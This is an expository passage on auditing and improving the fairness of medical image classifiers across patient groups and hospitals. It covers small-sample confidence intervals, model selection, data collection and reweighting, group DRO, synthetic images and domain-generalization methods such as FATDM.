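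A model can rank patients equally well in every group and still have different error rates at a shared threshold. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 1,757 chest X-rays chosen to represent five racial groups. For the "no finding" label, specificity (the share of negatives that the model gets right) differed significantly between groups, but AUROC, which measures ranking quality, did not. The ROC curves for Black and White patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them. Error rates at the fixed threshold should come first, since they describe the decisions that patients receive. AUROC can then help explain why those rates differ. Similar values across groups suggest shifted scores, as with the fake-face detectors, whereas different values mean that the model is also worse at telling one group's ill patients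 from its healthy ones.

Some common measures change with the disease rate even when the model doesn't. When 20% of patients are ill, as in group 2 at hospital A, the model that catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy is correct in 80% of its flags. Only 46% of its flags are correct when 5% of patients are ill, as in group 2 at hospital B. Sutariya and Petersen warn that F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve also change with the disease rate. They add that the usual calibration error, which compares predicted with actual risks, depends on sample size and so can make the model look worse calibrated for a small group.

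Whether to prioritize avoiding missed cases or false alarms depends on what happens after the model flags a patient. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) prioritizes avoiding missed cases in sepsis, where every hour of delay raises the risk of death, and compares groups at a fixed alarm rate. A false alarm from a model that predicts death in hospital can do more harm, for instance by prompting a premature conversation about ending treatment.

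Unequal error rates across groups don't prove that a model is flawed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose 90% of patients with a clear shadow on a scan have a disease, as do 30% of those with a faint one, and these rates are the same in both groups. The model predicts these probabilities correctly and flags anyone whose probability is above 50%. Group 1 has 100 patients with clear shadows and 100 with faint ones, so 120 are ill and the model catches 90 of them (75%). Group 2 has 50 patients with clear shadows and 150 with faint ones, so 90 are ill and the model catches 45 of them (50%).

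Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons between similar patients, such as those with equally faint shadows. These comparisons can show why a gap exists. But group 2's patients still go undiagnosed more often, and a lower threshold or a better scan may fix this. If the way patients entered the data was biased, neither kind of comparison is reliable without assumptions about that bias.

### How certain the results are

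For a true positive rate, only ill patients count towards the sample size. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. If a model catches four of hospital B's five ill patients in group 2, that gives 45% to 115%, which is impossible. The *Wilson interval*, which Sutariya and Petersen use, behaves better with small samples. For a measured rate $\hat p$, $n$ ill patients and $z=1.96$, it is

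$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If the model catches 160 of hospital A's 200 ill patients, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 74% to 85%. If it catches four of hospital B's five, the interval runs from 38% to 96%, so the model could be missing almost two thirds of such patients or hardly any. Even if it caught all five, the interval would run from 57% to 100%.

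An interval that wide is inconclusive, but developers can easily mistake it for evidence that there is no gap. Roy and colleagues note that an audit may find no gap because there is none, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in all three cases. In their synthetic data, the number of significant results for an attribute correlated only loosely with the size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided the gap by the smallest gap the sample could detect.

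Bootstrapping redraws from the same patients and doesn't add new ones. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used it to compare subgroups in predicting hospital deaths, and the intervals for smaller subgroups were often very wide. In the extreme case, the interval can also be far too narrow. If the model catches all five patients, every redraw gives 100%, so the interval has no width. Retraining the model from several random starts measures the stability of training, and Franco and colleagues warn against reading the spread in results as a confidence interval.

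Each of these intervals shows only how much the rate could vary with more patients from the same hospital. The 74% to 85% interval at hospital A doesn't measure how much the rate would change at hospital D, which only results from more hospitals could show.

### What three hospitals cannot show

Leave-one-domain-out testing runs into the same gaps as training. The table shows what each round offers for group 2.

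| Hospital left out | Group 2's ill patients in training | Group 2's ill patients in the test | 95% interval if the model catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 200 | 74% to 85% |
| B | 200 | 5 | 38% to 96% |
| C | 205 | 0 | none |

Leaving out hospital C produces a result for group 1 but none for group 2. Leaving out hospital B tests a model close to the final one, but on only five ill patients. Leaving out hospital A gives a precise result, but for a model that the developer doesn't intend to use and that has seen almost no ill patients from group 2.

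The round without hospital A is still worth running. If the model does well on group 2 at hospital A, it has probably learned from group 1 what the disease looks like in both groups, which is encouraging for hospital D. A bad result is harder to interpret because the model trained on so few group 2 patients, but it can be compared with the result for group 1 at the same hospital. If the model does badly on both groups, the scanner is a likely cause.

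Combining results across test rounds can obscure a small hospital's result or make the overall rate depend heavily on a few patients. Suppose the model catches 160 of 200 patients at hospital A and two of five at hospital B. Pooling the patients gives 79%, which is close to hospital A's rate of 80%. Averaging the two hospitals' rates gives 60%, but catching one more patient at hospital B would raise that average to 70%.

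None of the three hospitals can serve as the final test for group 2, so the developer needs a fourth with enough ill patients from that group. About 60 would give a confidence interval of roughly 10 points either side of an 80% detection rate. If 10% of patients have the disease, the developer would have to test about 600 people from group 2 to find that many. Without them, the report should say that nobody knows how the model treats group 2 at a new hospital.

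### Getting more from small samples

Statistical models can improve a small group's estimate by borrowing from larger ones. One simple version, *empirical Bayes*, pulls each measured rate $\hat p$ towards the overall rate $\mu$:

$$\text{estimate}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat p-\mu).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of the measured rate and $\tau$ is how much the real rates vary between cells. Suppose the overall rate is 80%, $\tau$ is 10 points, and the model catches two of hospital B's five cases. With a standard error of 18 points, the measured 40% becomes an estimate of about 70%. This estimate is sensible if hospital B resembles the others, but it obscures most of the evidence if a shortcut has failed there.

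In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested several methods that borrow information across groups, using records of diabetes patients. Their test samples had 5,000 records in 32 groups defined by race, age and sex, and almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 records. Borrowing made estimates much more accurate, especially for the small groups. Their own method fits a regression with terms for each attribute and each combination of attributes, and a penalty shrinks the terms that the data don't support. It also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% without making them too narrow. The intervals for missed cases stayed wide, and the researchers concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the groups differed.

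A developer could add the hospital to the regression as another attribute, but this wouldn't make up for missing data on a group at that hospital. Suppose the model catches 90% of both groups' ill patients at hospital A and 85% of group 1's at hospital C. With no data on group 2 at hospital C, the regression adds the separate effects of group and hospital and predicts 85%. This assumes that the change of hospital affects both groups equally, which is what the developer needs to test. If the model relies on hospital A's contrast to recognize the disease in group 2, the real figure could be close to zero.

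The same assumption can be less obvious when it is built into a statistical model. *Fairboard* (2026) fitted a Bayesian model to the results of 18 image-segmentation models on 569 patients, with separate terms for sex, age and data source. The Bayesian model has no term combining sex and source, so it can't detect when segmentation is worse for one sex at only one source.

Hospitals that won't share patient records may still share summaries. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines results from several users of the same model, using only each group's average, sample size and estimated variance. Adding data from one other user improved accuracy. The method assumes that individual results vary equally in every group and that the groups' true averages follow a normal distribution. One of the paper's simple baselines could mislead this kind of audit because it assigns the overall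 average to a group with no data. At hospital C, it would report group 1's result as group 2's.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of false alarms. With 20 separate groups and a 5% error rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A simple correction is to use stricter intervals. Five of the six combinations of hospital and group have ill patients, and if each of the five gets a 99% interval, the chance that all five intervals contain the true values is at least about 95%. Hospital A's interval for group 2 then widens slightly, to 72–86%, and hospital B's widens to 28–98%.

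*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers bounds that hold for a collection of overlapping groups at once, and a less strict method that flags groups while limiting the expected share of false flags. Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to 58 groups in the COMPAS data, looking for false positive rates more than 5 points above average, with the expected share of false flags limited to 10%. Both methods need an independent sample from the population of interest, and their guarantees hold only in large samples. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also tests whether gaps exceed a tolerated size, but its simulation of many groups has about 38 observations in each, and none of these methods would help much with only five patients.

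### Choosing among trained versions

Developers must choose the model's settings and final version before the last test, and the rule they use to choose can matter as much as the training method. Suppose they compare a third version with the two described earlier, again on a random 20% of patients from the three hospitals.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's ill patients caught, of 340 | 306 | 299 | 325 |
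| Group 2's ill patients caught, of 41 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 83 | 87 | 84 |
| Accuracy on the worst class (the ill) | 83.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on the worst group of ill patients | 29% | 85% | 29% |

Selecting by average accuracy gives version 1. Selecting by worst-class accuracy gives version 3, which misses as many of group 2's ill patients as version 1 does. Selecting by worst-group accuracy, with groups split by class, gives version 2. The worst-class rule needs no group labels, and Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective in *Change is Hard*. It fails here because 340 of the 381 ill patients are in group 1. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data recorded over time, lists selection by the worst domain as another option. That would do little for group 2, which makes up 2% of hospital B's patients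 and none of hospital C's.

The worst-group rule can still favour a version that depends on hospital A's scanner, because 40 of group 2's 41 ill patients come from there. Applying the rule to the hospital left out in each round would avoid this, but only hospital A has enough ill patients from group 2 for a meaningful result. When hospital A is left out, the model trains on at most one ill patient from group 2, so the developer would be choosing the settings that best carry over what the model learned from group 1. This is risky unless the disease looks alike in both groups. Yang and colleagues' rule of choosing the network whose features reveal least about a patient's group carries a similar risk.

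Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three sources of data for model selection. Choosing a model on held-out patients from the training domains assumes that the new domain will be similar to those domains. Choosing by leave-one-domain-out results assumes that the new domain comes from the same population of domains. Choosing on the test domain itself requires access that a developer doesn't have. With empirical risk minimization (ERM), the average accuracies were 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%, respectively.

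Leave-one-domain-out selection scores low mostly because of Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Across the other six datasets, it differs from the first rule by an average of only 0.8 points. Leaving a domain out also shrinks the training data, which is partly why *OoD-Bench* (2021) uses a separate validation domain instead. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also tries a separate validation domain. With three hospitals, using hospital A for validation would remove 98% of group 2's ill patients from the training data.

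Tuning on the test domain inflates results because the developer keeps whichever version happened to do best there. Suppose each of 20 versions would catch 60% of group 2's ill patients in the long run, and the developer tests them all on the five such patients at hospital B. If the versions' results were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one caught all five. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the chosen version's score is still too high on average.

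Selecting models on test-domain data can change which method looks best. Invariant risk minimization, a method that seeks features for which one classifier works best in every domain, scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on the training domains and 70.2% when they selected on the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller effects on more natural images. On three domains of NICO++, selecting a model separately for each domain on its test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points, while selecting one model for all three raised it by 0.72 points. The paper therefore recommends testing each model on several unseen domains.

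Information about the test domain can also leak into a model before training starts. Most image models start from a network already trained on a large public collection. Yu and colleagues found that on one benchmark, training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy in new domains, compared with 65.5% when they retrained all of it. The good results there came largely from the earlier training rather than from the source domains. A developer who starts from a public medical model should check whether scans from the final test hospital were in that model's training data.

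## Collecting, reweighting and generating data to fill the gaps

A developer who has found the gaps around group 2 can try to fill them before changing the training method. Collecting scans from more patients adds information about the group. Reweighting doesn't, because it only makes existing patients count for more. A generator produces new images, but they reflect the scans it was trained on and the assumptions built into it about how to combine them.

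### How error falls as a group's sample grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group $g$ as

$$\text{error}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training samples from the group and $n$ is the total. Only the group's own data can reduce the first term, while anyone's data can reduce the second. The last term is error that no amount of data removes. If group membership doesn't matter for the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total counts.

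The exponent $p$ sets how fast the first term shrinks as a group's sample grows. It was about 0.5 for photographs of animals and vehicles, so doubling a group's sample cut the term by about 30%. For skin-lesion patients aged 55 or over, it was 0.2, so doubling the sample cut the term by only 13%.

The first samples from a group improve accuracy on it the most, so even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should usually oversample a small group. If groups differ only in their population shares $\gamma_g$, the best training share is proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$. With $p=0.5$, a group that makes up 8.4% of the population should make up about 17% of the training data.

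The fitted curves are too unstable to give exact targets. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to forecast the best share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000. The forecasts ranged from nearly 0% to 82%.

Later work found that a group's share of the data sometimes hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) held the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs was as accurate for older patients when fine-tuned without their data as when fine-tuned only on it, though its earlier training data had included older patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data left that source out.

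Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how much the distribution of the model's features differs between two groups in the same class. They measure this by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in each class, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. The bound assumes that the features stay fixed.

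Imaging attributes generally separated the features more than demographic attributes did. In two large radiology models, balancing the fine-tuning data by type of view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. This suggests that the scanner a group's images come from may matter more than the number of images.

The developer can't measure the distance at hospital C, which has no group 2 patients, but could measure it at hospital A. If the two groups' ill patients have similar features there, training on group 1's patients probably gives the model much of what it needs for group 2. However, small samples inflate the estimated distance. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse their result to avoid investing in data from marginalized groups.

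### Two hundred more patients from hospital A or hospital C

Suppose the developer can afford to scan 200 more group 2 patients, at either hospital A or hospital C. The 200 would include 40 ill patients at hospital A, or 20 at hospital C if the disease is as common there in group 2 as in group 1.

The table uses the two signs of disease from the earlier example: brightness, which works only on hospital A's scanner, and texture, which works everywhere. It is based on the assumption that texture is right for 95% of the new patients at either hospital.

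| | Now | 200 more from A | 200 more from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2's ill patients | 205 | 245 | 225 |
| Standard error of a pooled rate for them, relative to now | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Share of group 2 who are ill outside hospital A | 5% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Group 2 patients whom brightness classifies correctly | 1,051 | 1,242 | 1,231 |
| Group 2 patients whom texture classifies correctly | 1,050 | 1,240 | 1,240 |

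Collecting data at hospital A reduces sampling noise slightly more than collecting at hospital C, because hospital A supplies more ill patients. But with hospital A's patients added, the brightness rule still has a lower training error than the texture rule, so ERM would still learn the shortcut. The brightness rule misses all 20 ill patients at hospital C, so adding that hospital's patients gives the texture rule the lower error. It also brings group 2's disease rate outside hospital A closer to group 1's 10%, which weakens the base-rate shortcut.

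Hospital C is therefore the better choice, unless the model will only run on scanners like hospital A's. Choosing hospital C raises the standard error by four points. The developer could also set aside some of the new patients for testing. If the model caught 16 of the 20 ill patients in that test set, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 58% to 92%. That is wide, but the developer currently has no estimate for hospital C.

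A method that counts only groups would miss this difference. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, recommend the sample with the largest *effective sample size* that the budget allows:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/\bar p_g}.$$

Here $q_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target population and $\bar p_g$ is its share of the collected sample. In their example, a state's adults are 25% active and 75% inactive, and a planner has $1,000 to estimate average body mass index. A rural clinic with the same mix charges $2 per person, and an urban clinic where 80% are active charges $1. Spending everything at the rural clinic gives an effective sample size of 500. The best plan samples 424 rural and 152 urban people, which gives an effective sample size of about 529.

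If the developer gives both patient groups equal weight, the hospital data have an effective sample size of about 4,030. Adding 200 patients from group 2 raises it to about 4,690, whichever hospital they come from. The formula is valid only if outcomes within a group are the same at every hospital, and a scanner shortcut makes them differ.

### Buying from the cheapest source

The cheapest group 2 patients may be the wrong ones to buy. Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish (2021), in *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration*, study how to meet a quota for each group at the lowest cost. In their setting, the buyer pays for a record before knowing which group it belongs to. If a record from source $i$ costs $C_i$ and a share $P_{ij}$ of that source's records belong to group $j$, the expected cost of one record from the group is

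$$\frac{C_i}{P_{ij}}.$$

The algorithm finds the cheapest source for each group that is still short of its quota. It then buys records for the most expensive of these groups from that group's cheapest source. It keeps any useful records from other groups, so searching for a rare group also helps fill the common groups' quotas.

Nargesian and two colleagues presented this as optimal for two groups when all sources cost the same. *Data distribution tailoring revisited* (Chang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which all three also co-wrote, gives a counterexample. One source has 40% of its records from the rare group and the other has 10%, and the buyer needs one rare record and 11 common ones. Pursuing the rare group first takes 13.06 purchases on average, compared with 13.01 when pursuing the common group first. The difference is tiny. The paper's revised algorithm also takes into account how many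 records are still needed from each group.

Suppose a scan costs $100 at every hospital. One in six of hospital A's patients belongs to group 2, so finding one costs $600 on average, compared with $5,100 at hospital B. Finding an ill group 2 patient costs $3,000 at hospital A and $102,000 at hospital B. A developer filling a quota for group 2 as a whole would therefore always return to hospital A, because it costs less.

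The developer can avoid this by setting a separate quota for each combination of hospital, group and class. The formula then can't give a price for hospital C, because it divides by group 2's share of patients there, which is zero. Somebody has to find out why group 2 patients don't reach that hospital. It may be possible to recruit them through local clinics or find another hospital that has the same scanner and treats them. Rolf and colleagues caution that targeted collection can subject a group to extra surveillance or sidestep consent.

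### When an added dataset does harm

The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes combining data sources as a very effective way to represent every group sufficiently, but adding a source can also make a model perform worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-lesion model on 16,965 images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of them, all showing benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUROC on the other studies' patients from 0.890 to 0.905.

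Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this systematically with four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained one network on a single hospital's scans and another on the same scans plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on scans from both hospitals. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy among four groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital.

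Adding scans from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. When the researchers trimmed the combined data to the size of the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

They attribute the harm to differences in disease rates. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the scans from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) but only 1.3% of those from Bethesda (NIH), so a network trained on both can use a scan's source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. This improves accuracy for ill patients in Boston and healthy ones in Bethesda, and reduces it for the rest. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. The shortcut is easy to learn, since a network could identify which of the four collections a scan came from 73% of the time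 using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

The researchers also tried removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing did better than the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but better than training on the single hospital only 33 times. In the other 61 cases, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data.

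Compton and colleagues did not compare protected groups, but the mechanism applies to group 2. If hospital C sent data only from healthy group 2 patients, the model could learn to label everyone from that group on that scanner as healthy, or as ill if the hospital sent data only from ill ones. The developer should ask for data from consecutive patients and compare disease rates within each group as well as overall.

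Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, did compare demographic groups. They trained models to predict death in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. To choose which hospitals to add, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as close if it confused them. This distance weakly predicted how well a model would transfer (correlation −0.30). Differences in the hospitals' mix of age, race and sex did not significantly predict transfer.

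| Target hospital | Worst-group accuracy, own data only | With the three closest hospitals | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 32.9 points, falling to 5.0 |
| 199 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 19.8 points, rising to 44.8 |

At hospital 199, the overall AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.855, but the worst group's accuracy fell by 25 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the swings, which seems likely with 400 test patients split into subgroups. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the overall score can be misleading than that adding hospitals harmed anyone. A developer who adds a hospital should train the model with and without it and compare the error rates in every cell.

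### Five patients who count as two hundred

If no new patients are available, the developer can give the existing ones different weights. *Importance weighting* multiplies each patient's loss by the ratio of the group's desired share to its actual share. To match hospital A's 200 group 2 positives, each of hospital B's five must count

$$\frac{200}{5}=40$$

times.

This weighting can keep a model from relying on a shortcut. In the example, it raises texture's score to 1,245 and leaves brightness's at 1,051, so the model would use texture.

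But the choice then rests on five people. If four of them happen to have pacemakers, a pacemaker becomes a sign of disease with the weight of 160 patients behind it. Harding and colleagues' formula shows how much precision this costs. With hospitals in place of groups and half the weight on each, the effective sample size of group 2's 205 positives is

$$\frac{205}{\dfrac{0.5^2}{200/205}+\dfrac{0.5^2}{5/205}}\approx 19.5.$$

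An average over these weighted patients is about as precise as an average over 20 patients drawn evenly from the two hospitals. More generally, Rolf and colleagues point out that weighting becomes unreliable when a group is severely underrepresented.

Drawing the five patients more often during training has the same limit. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* that balanced sampling keeps redrawing the same few examples when a class has few examples in a domain. A large network can also memorize five scans, and their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 40 changes almost nothing.

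At hospital C the required weight is 200 divided by zero, so no weight can help.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Importance weighting fixes the weights before training. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) adjusts them during training, by looking for the model whose worst group does as well as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

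Sagawa and colleagues proposed an algorithm that gives each group a starting weight. After each batch of training data, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high loss relative to the others, then updates the model using the new weights. Groups that the model already handles well gradually lose influence.

Whether the method removes the shortcut can depend on how the developer defines groups. If all of group 2's positives are combined into one group, misclassifying all five at hospital B adds only 2.4 percentage points to that group's error, and the method may not remove the shortcut. If each cell is its own group, the brightness rule has a 100% error rate in hospital B's cell, which quickly becomes the group with the highest error.

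That cell still has five patients. If one has the wrong label, a model that follows the true signs of disease can't get the cell's error below 20%, so the method may keep giving the cell extra weight at the expense of other patients. If the network memorizes all five, the cell's training loss falls to about zero and the method shifts weight to other cells, even if the model would get a sixth such patient wrong. The average loss for hospital C's empty cells is undefined. In practice the method leaves them out, so the "worst group" is only the worst of the groups with data.

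Rolf and colleagues found that group DRO reduced group errors more than importance weighting did, both on skin lesions and on photographs of animals and vehicles. The gains were largest when one group was very scarce, but they were smaller than those from a well-composed training set. Group DRO may help little in new domains. In Yang, Yao and colleagues' results on four object-recognition benchmarks with uneven classes, group DRO averaged 57.4% accuracy and ERM averaged 57.3%.

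### Synthetic patients

Image generators can add scans without recruiting anyone. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image, guided by a description such as "group 2, ill". Ktena and colleagues proposed using such images to supplement medical training data because expert labelling can be too expensive and some conditions are too rare for targeted collection. They found that synthetic images made medical classifiers fairer under distribution shift.

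In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an image generator to fill demographic gaps. Its training samples rare combinations of group and disease more often and penalizes it for producing only the common ones. Physicians also chose one image from each pair they were shown, and further training steered the generator towards their choices. The researchers then trained classifiers on real and synthetic images together. Lower figures in the table indicate fairer results.

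| Images | Groups | Equal opportunity gap, before and after | Demographic parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Skin tone | 7.56, 2.70 | 18.22, 4.51 |
| Chest X-ray | Sex | 0.61, 0.49 | 1.61, 0.21 |
| Brain MRI | Under 75, 75 and over | 1.68, 0.66 | 2.68, 1.66 |

The skin result is the most impressive because only 10.6% of those images show dark skin. In chest X-rays, the AUROC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, closer to the 0.76 for women, so the gap narrowed because performance improved for men rather than because it fell for women.

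Other results are weaker. On chest X-rays, four of the five rival generators had a smaller equal opportunity gap than the method. In the brain results, the two gap measures differ by exactly 1.00 for six of the seven methods, so they provide little separate evidence. The classifiers also used reweighting, so it is hard to tell how much the generated images contributed. On three outside datasets, the method was competitive but did not score best on every fairness measure.

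Li and colleagues also showed experts a real and a generated image side by side and asked which better matched the signs of the disease. The experts chose the generated image in 85% of skin comparisons, 55% of chest comparisons and 25% of brain comparisons. If the real and generated images were equally convincing, each figure would be about 50%. The generated brain images evidently match the signs of disease less well than real ones. The skin result is ambiguous, because a generator that produced only textbook cases would also score well, and a model needs to learn from atypical cases too.

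None of this tests a group that is missing from one domain, although the chest data do contain a class tied to one domain. CheXpert has four of the five classes, but its scans predate the pandemic, so the COVID-19 images must come from the other, much smaller collection. A generator trained on both could learn the smaller collection's visual style as part of the disease.

*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* applies a similar approach to intensive-care records. Its generator can produce groups of patients whose demographic mix differs from that of the real data. But the real data come from a single hospital, so the paper can't show whether the records generated for a group would be realistic at another hospital.

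### Inventing group 2 at hospital C

A generator that has never seen group 2 at hospital C has to combine what it knows about the group from hospital A with what it knows about the hospital from group 1. Suppose diseased tissue has an average brightness of 60 in group 1 at hospital A, 50 in group 1 at hospital C, and 80 in group 2 at hospital A. If the generator assumes that changing hospital lowers brightness by the same amount in both groups, it will produce

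$$80+(50-60)=70$$

for group 2 at hospital C. If it assumes that brightness changes by the same proportion, it will produce about 67. But group 2's extra brightness comes from hospital A's scanner, and the real figure at hospital C might be 50. The existing scans fit all three answers.

A wrong guess could reinforce the shortcut as well as waste effort. If the developer added 200 synthetic group 2 patients from hospital C, with bright tissue in all 20 ill patients and no healthy ones, predictions based on brightness would be correct for all 200. Those based on texture would be correct for about 190, as before. The totals would be 1,251 for brightness and 1,240 for texture, so the model would rely on brightness, the shortcut. With 200 real patients from the same hospital, it would have relied on texture.

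The usual check on image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, so it can't be used for an empty cell, which has no real images. Experts can judge whether a scan shows the disease, but they may never have seen a group 2 patient scanned at hospital C.

The developer could instead hide a cell that has patients, use the generator to fill it, and compare the results with the real scans. Hiding group 1 at hospital C would leave 2,000 real patients for the comparison. Poor results would be a good reason to abandon the generator, but good results would be only mildly reassuring, because the generator might handle group 1 well and still carry hospital A's contrast over to group 2. Hiding group 2 at hospital B would be closer to the actual gap, but only five of those patients are ill.

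A generator also trained on outside data may have learned information that is missing from the three hospitals' data. If the outside data included group 2 scans from the same type of scanner as hospital C's, the generator's output would have some basis in real patients. The developer should check for such scans and use them directly if they are available.

The only direct check is to test the finished model on real group 2 patients at hospital C. About 60 of them need to be ill for the result to be reasonably precise. Synthetic patients can't replace real ones in this test because they would share the generator's mistakes. The audit table should list synthetic patients separately, so that hospital C's empty cells still show zero.

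## Training methods that aim to carry fairness to unseen domains

Penalizing a model during training for treating groups differently at hospitals A, B and C may not make it fair at hospital D. Pham and colleagues added a fairness penalty to every method they tested on chest X-rays. With the existing methods, fairness in the training domains did not carry over well to the domain left out of training.

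Methods designed for this problem also penalize differences between domains. Pham and colleagues minimize

$$L_{\text{class}}+\omega L_{\text{fair}}+\gamma L_{\text{inv}}.$$

The first term penalizes wrong diagnoses, the second penalizes differences between groups at the source hospitals, and the third penalizes differences in the model's features between hospitals. The developer sets the weights $\omega$ and $\gamma$. The methods below roughly follow this plan, but they compare different sets of patients, so a gap in the data affects each differently.

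### Matching each class and group across hospitals

Pham and colleagues call their method FATDM, short for Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching. It starts from a bound on unfairness at the new hospital. For each class, they take the average predicted probability of disease in each group and find the difference between the groups. The sum of the two differences is the unfairness $\varepsilon$. With $N$ source domains $S_i$, a target $T$, scans $X$ and features $Z$, their Theorem 3 is

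$$\varepsilon_T\le\frac1N\sum_{i}\varepsilon_{S_i}+\sqrt2\,\min_i\sum_{y,g}d_{JS}\big(P_T^{X\mid y,g},P_{S_i}^{X\mid y,g}\big)+\sqrt2\,\max_{i,j}\sum_{y,g}d_{JS}\big(P_{S_i}^{Z\mid y,g},P_{S_j}^{Z\mid y,g}\big).$$

As before, the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Training can reduce the first and third terms, which are the unfairness at the source hospitals and the differences between their features. It can't reduce the second, which compares hospital D's raw scans with those of the most similar source hospital. That term can easily make the bound useless, because the unfairness can't exceed 2. If hospital D's scans are easy to tell from the other hospitals' in all four combinations of class and group, the distances are near 1 and the second term is close to $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$. Such distances are realistic,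 since Howard and colleagues' networks could recognize the hospital behind a tumour slide almost perfectly. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing what to penalize in training than as a guarantee of fairness.

In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025) also object that equal average scores don't ensure equal decisions. Suppose every ill patient in group 1 gets a score of 0.6, while half of group 2's ill patients get 1.0 and the other half get 0.2. Both averages are 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 catches all of group 1's ill patients and only half of group 2's. However, Pham and colleagues also ran their experiments with a measure that compares whole distributions of scores.

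To make the features match, a developer could train discriminators, one for each class and one for each combination of class and group. Two classes and two groups would need six, and Pham and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable as the number grows. FATDM uses two stages instead:

1. Train two image translators. Each turns a scan from one hospital into a version that looks as if another hospital had taken it. One translator preserves the patient's class, and the other preserves both class and group.
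2. Train the diagnostic model to give each scan and its translated versions nearly the same features, while also minimizing wrong diagnoses and differences between groups.

Their Theorem 5 shows that matching scans in this way also matches the distributions, provided that perfect, reversible translations between the hospitals exist.

The second translator is needed because hospitals differ in their mix of groups. Group 2 makes up 17% of hospital A's ill patients but 1% of hospital B's, so matching the two hospitals' ill patients without regard to group would match different mixtures of people. Pham and colleagues saw this problem in their data, where matching within each class did not produce a match within each class and group.

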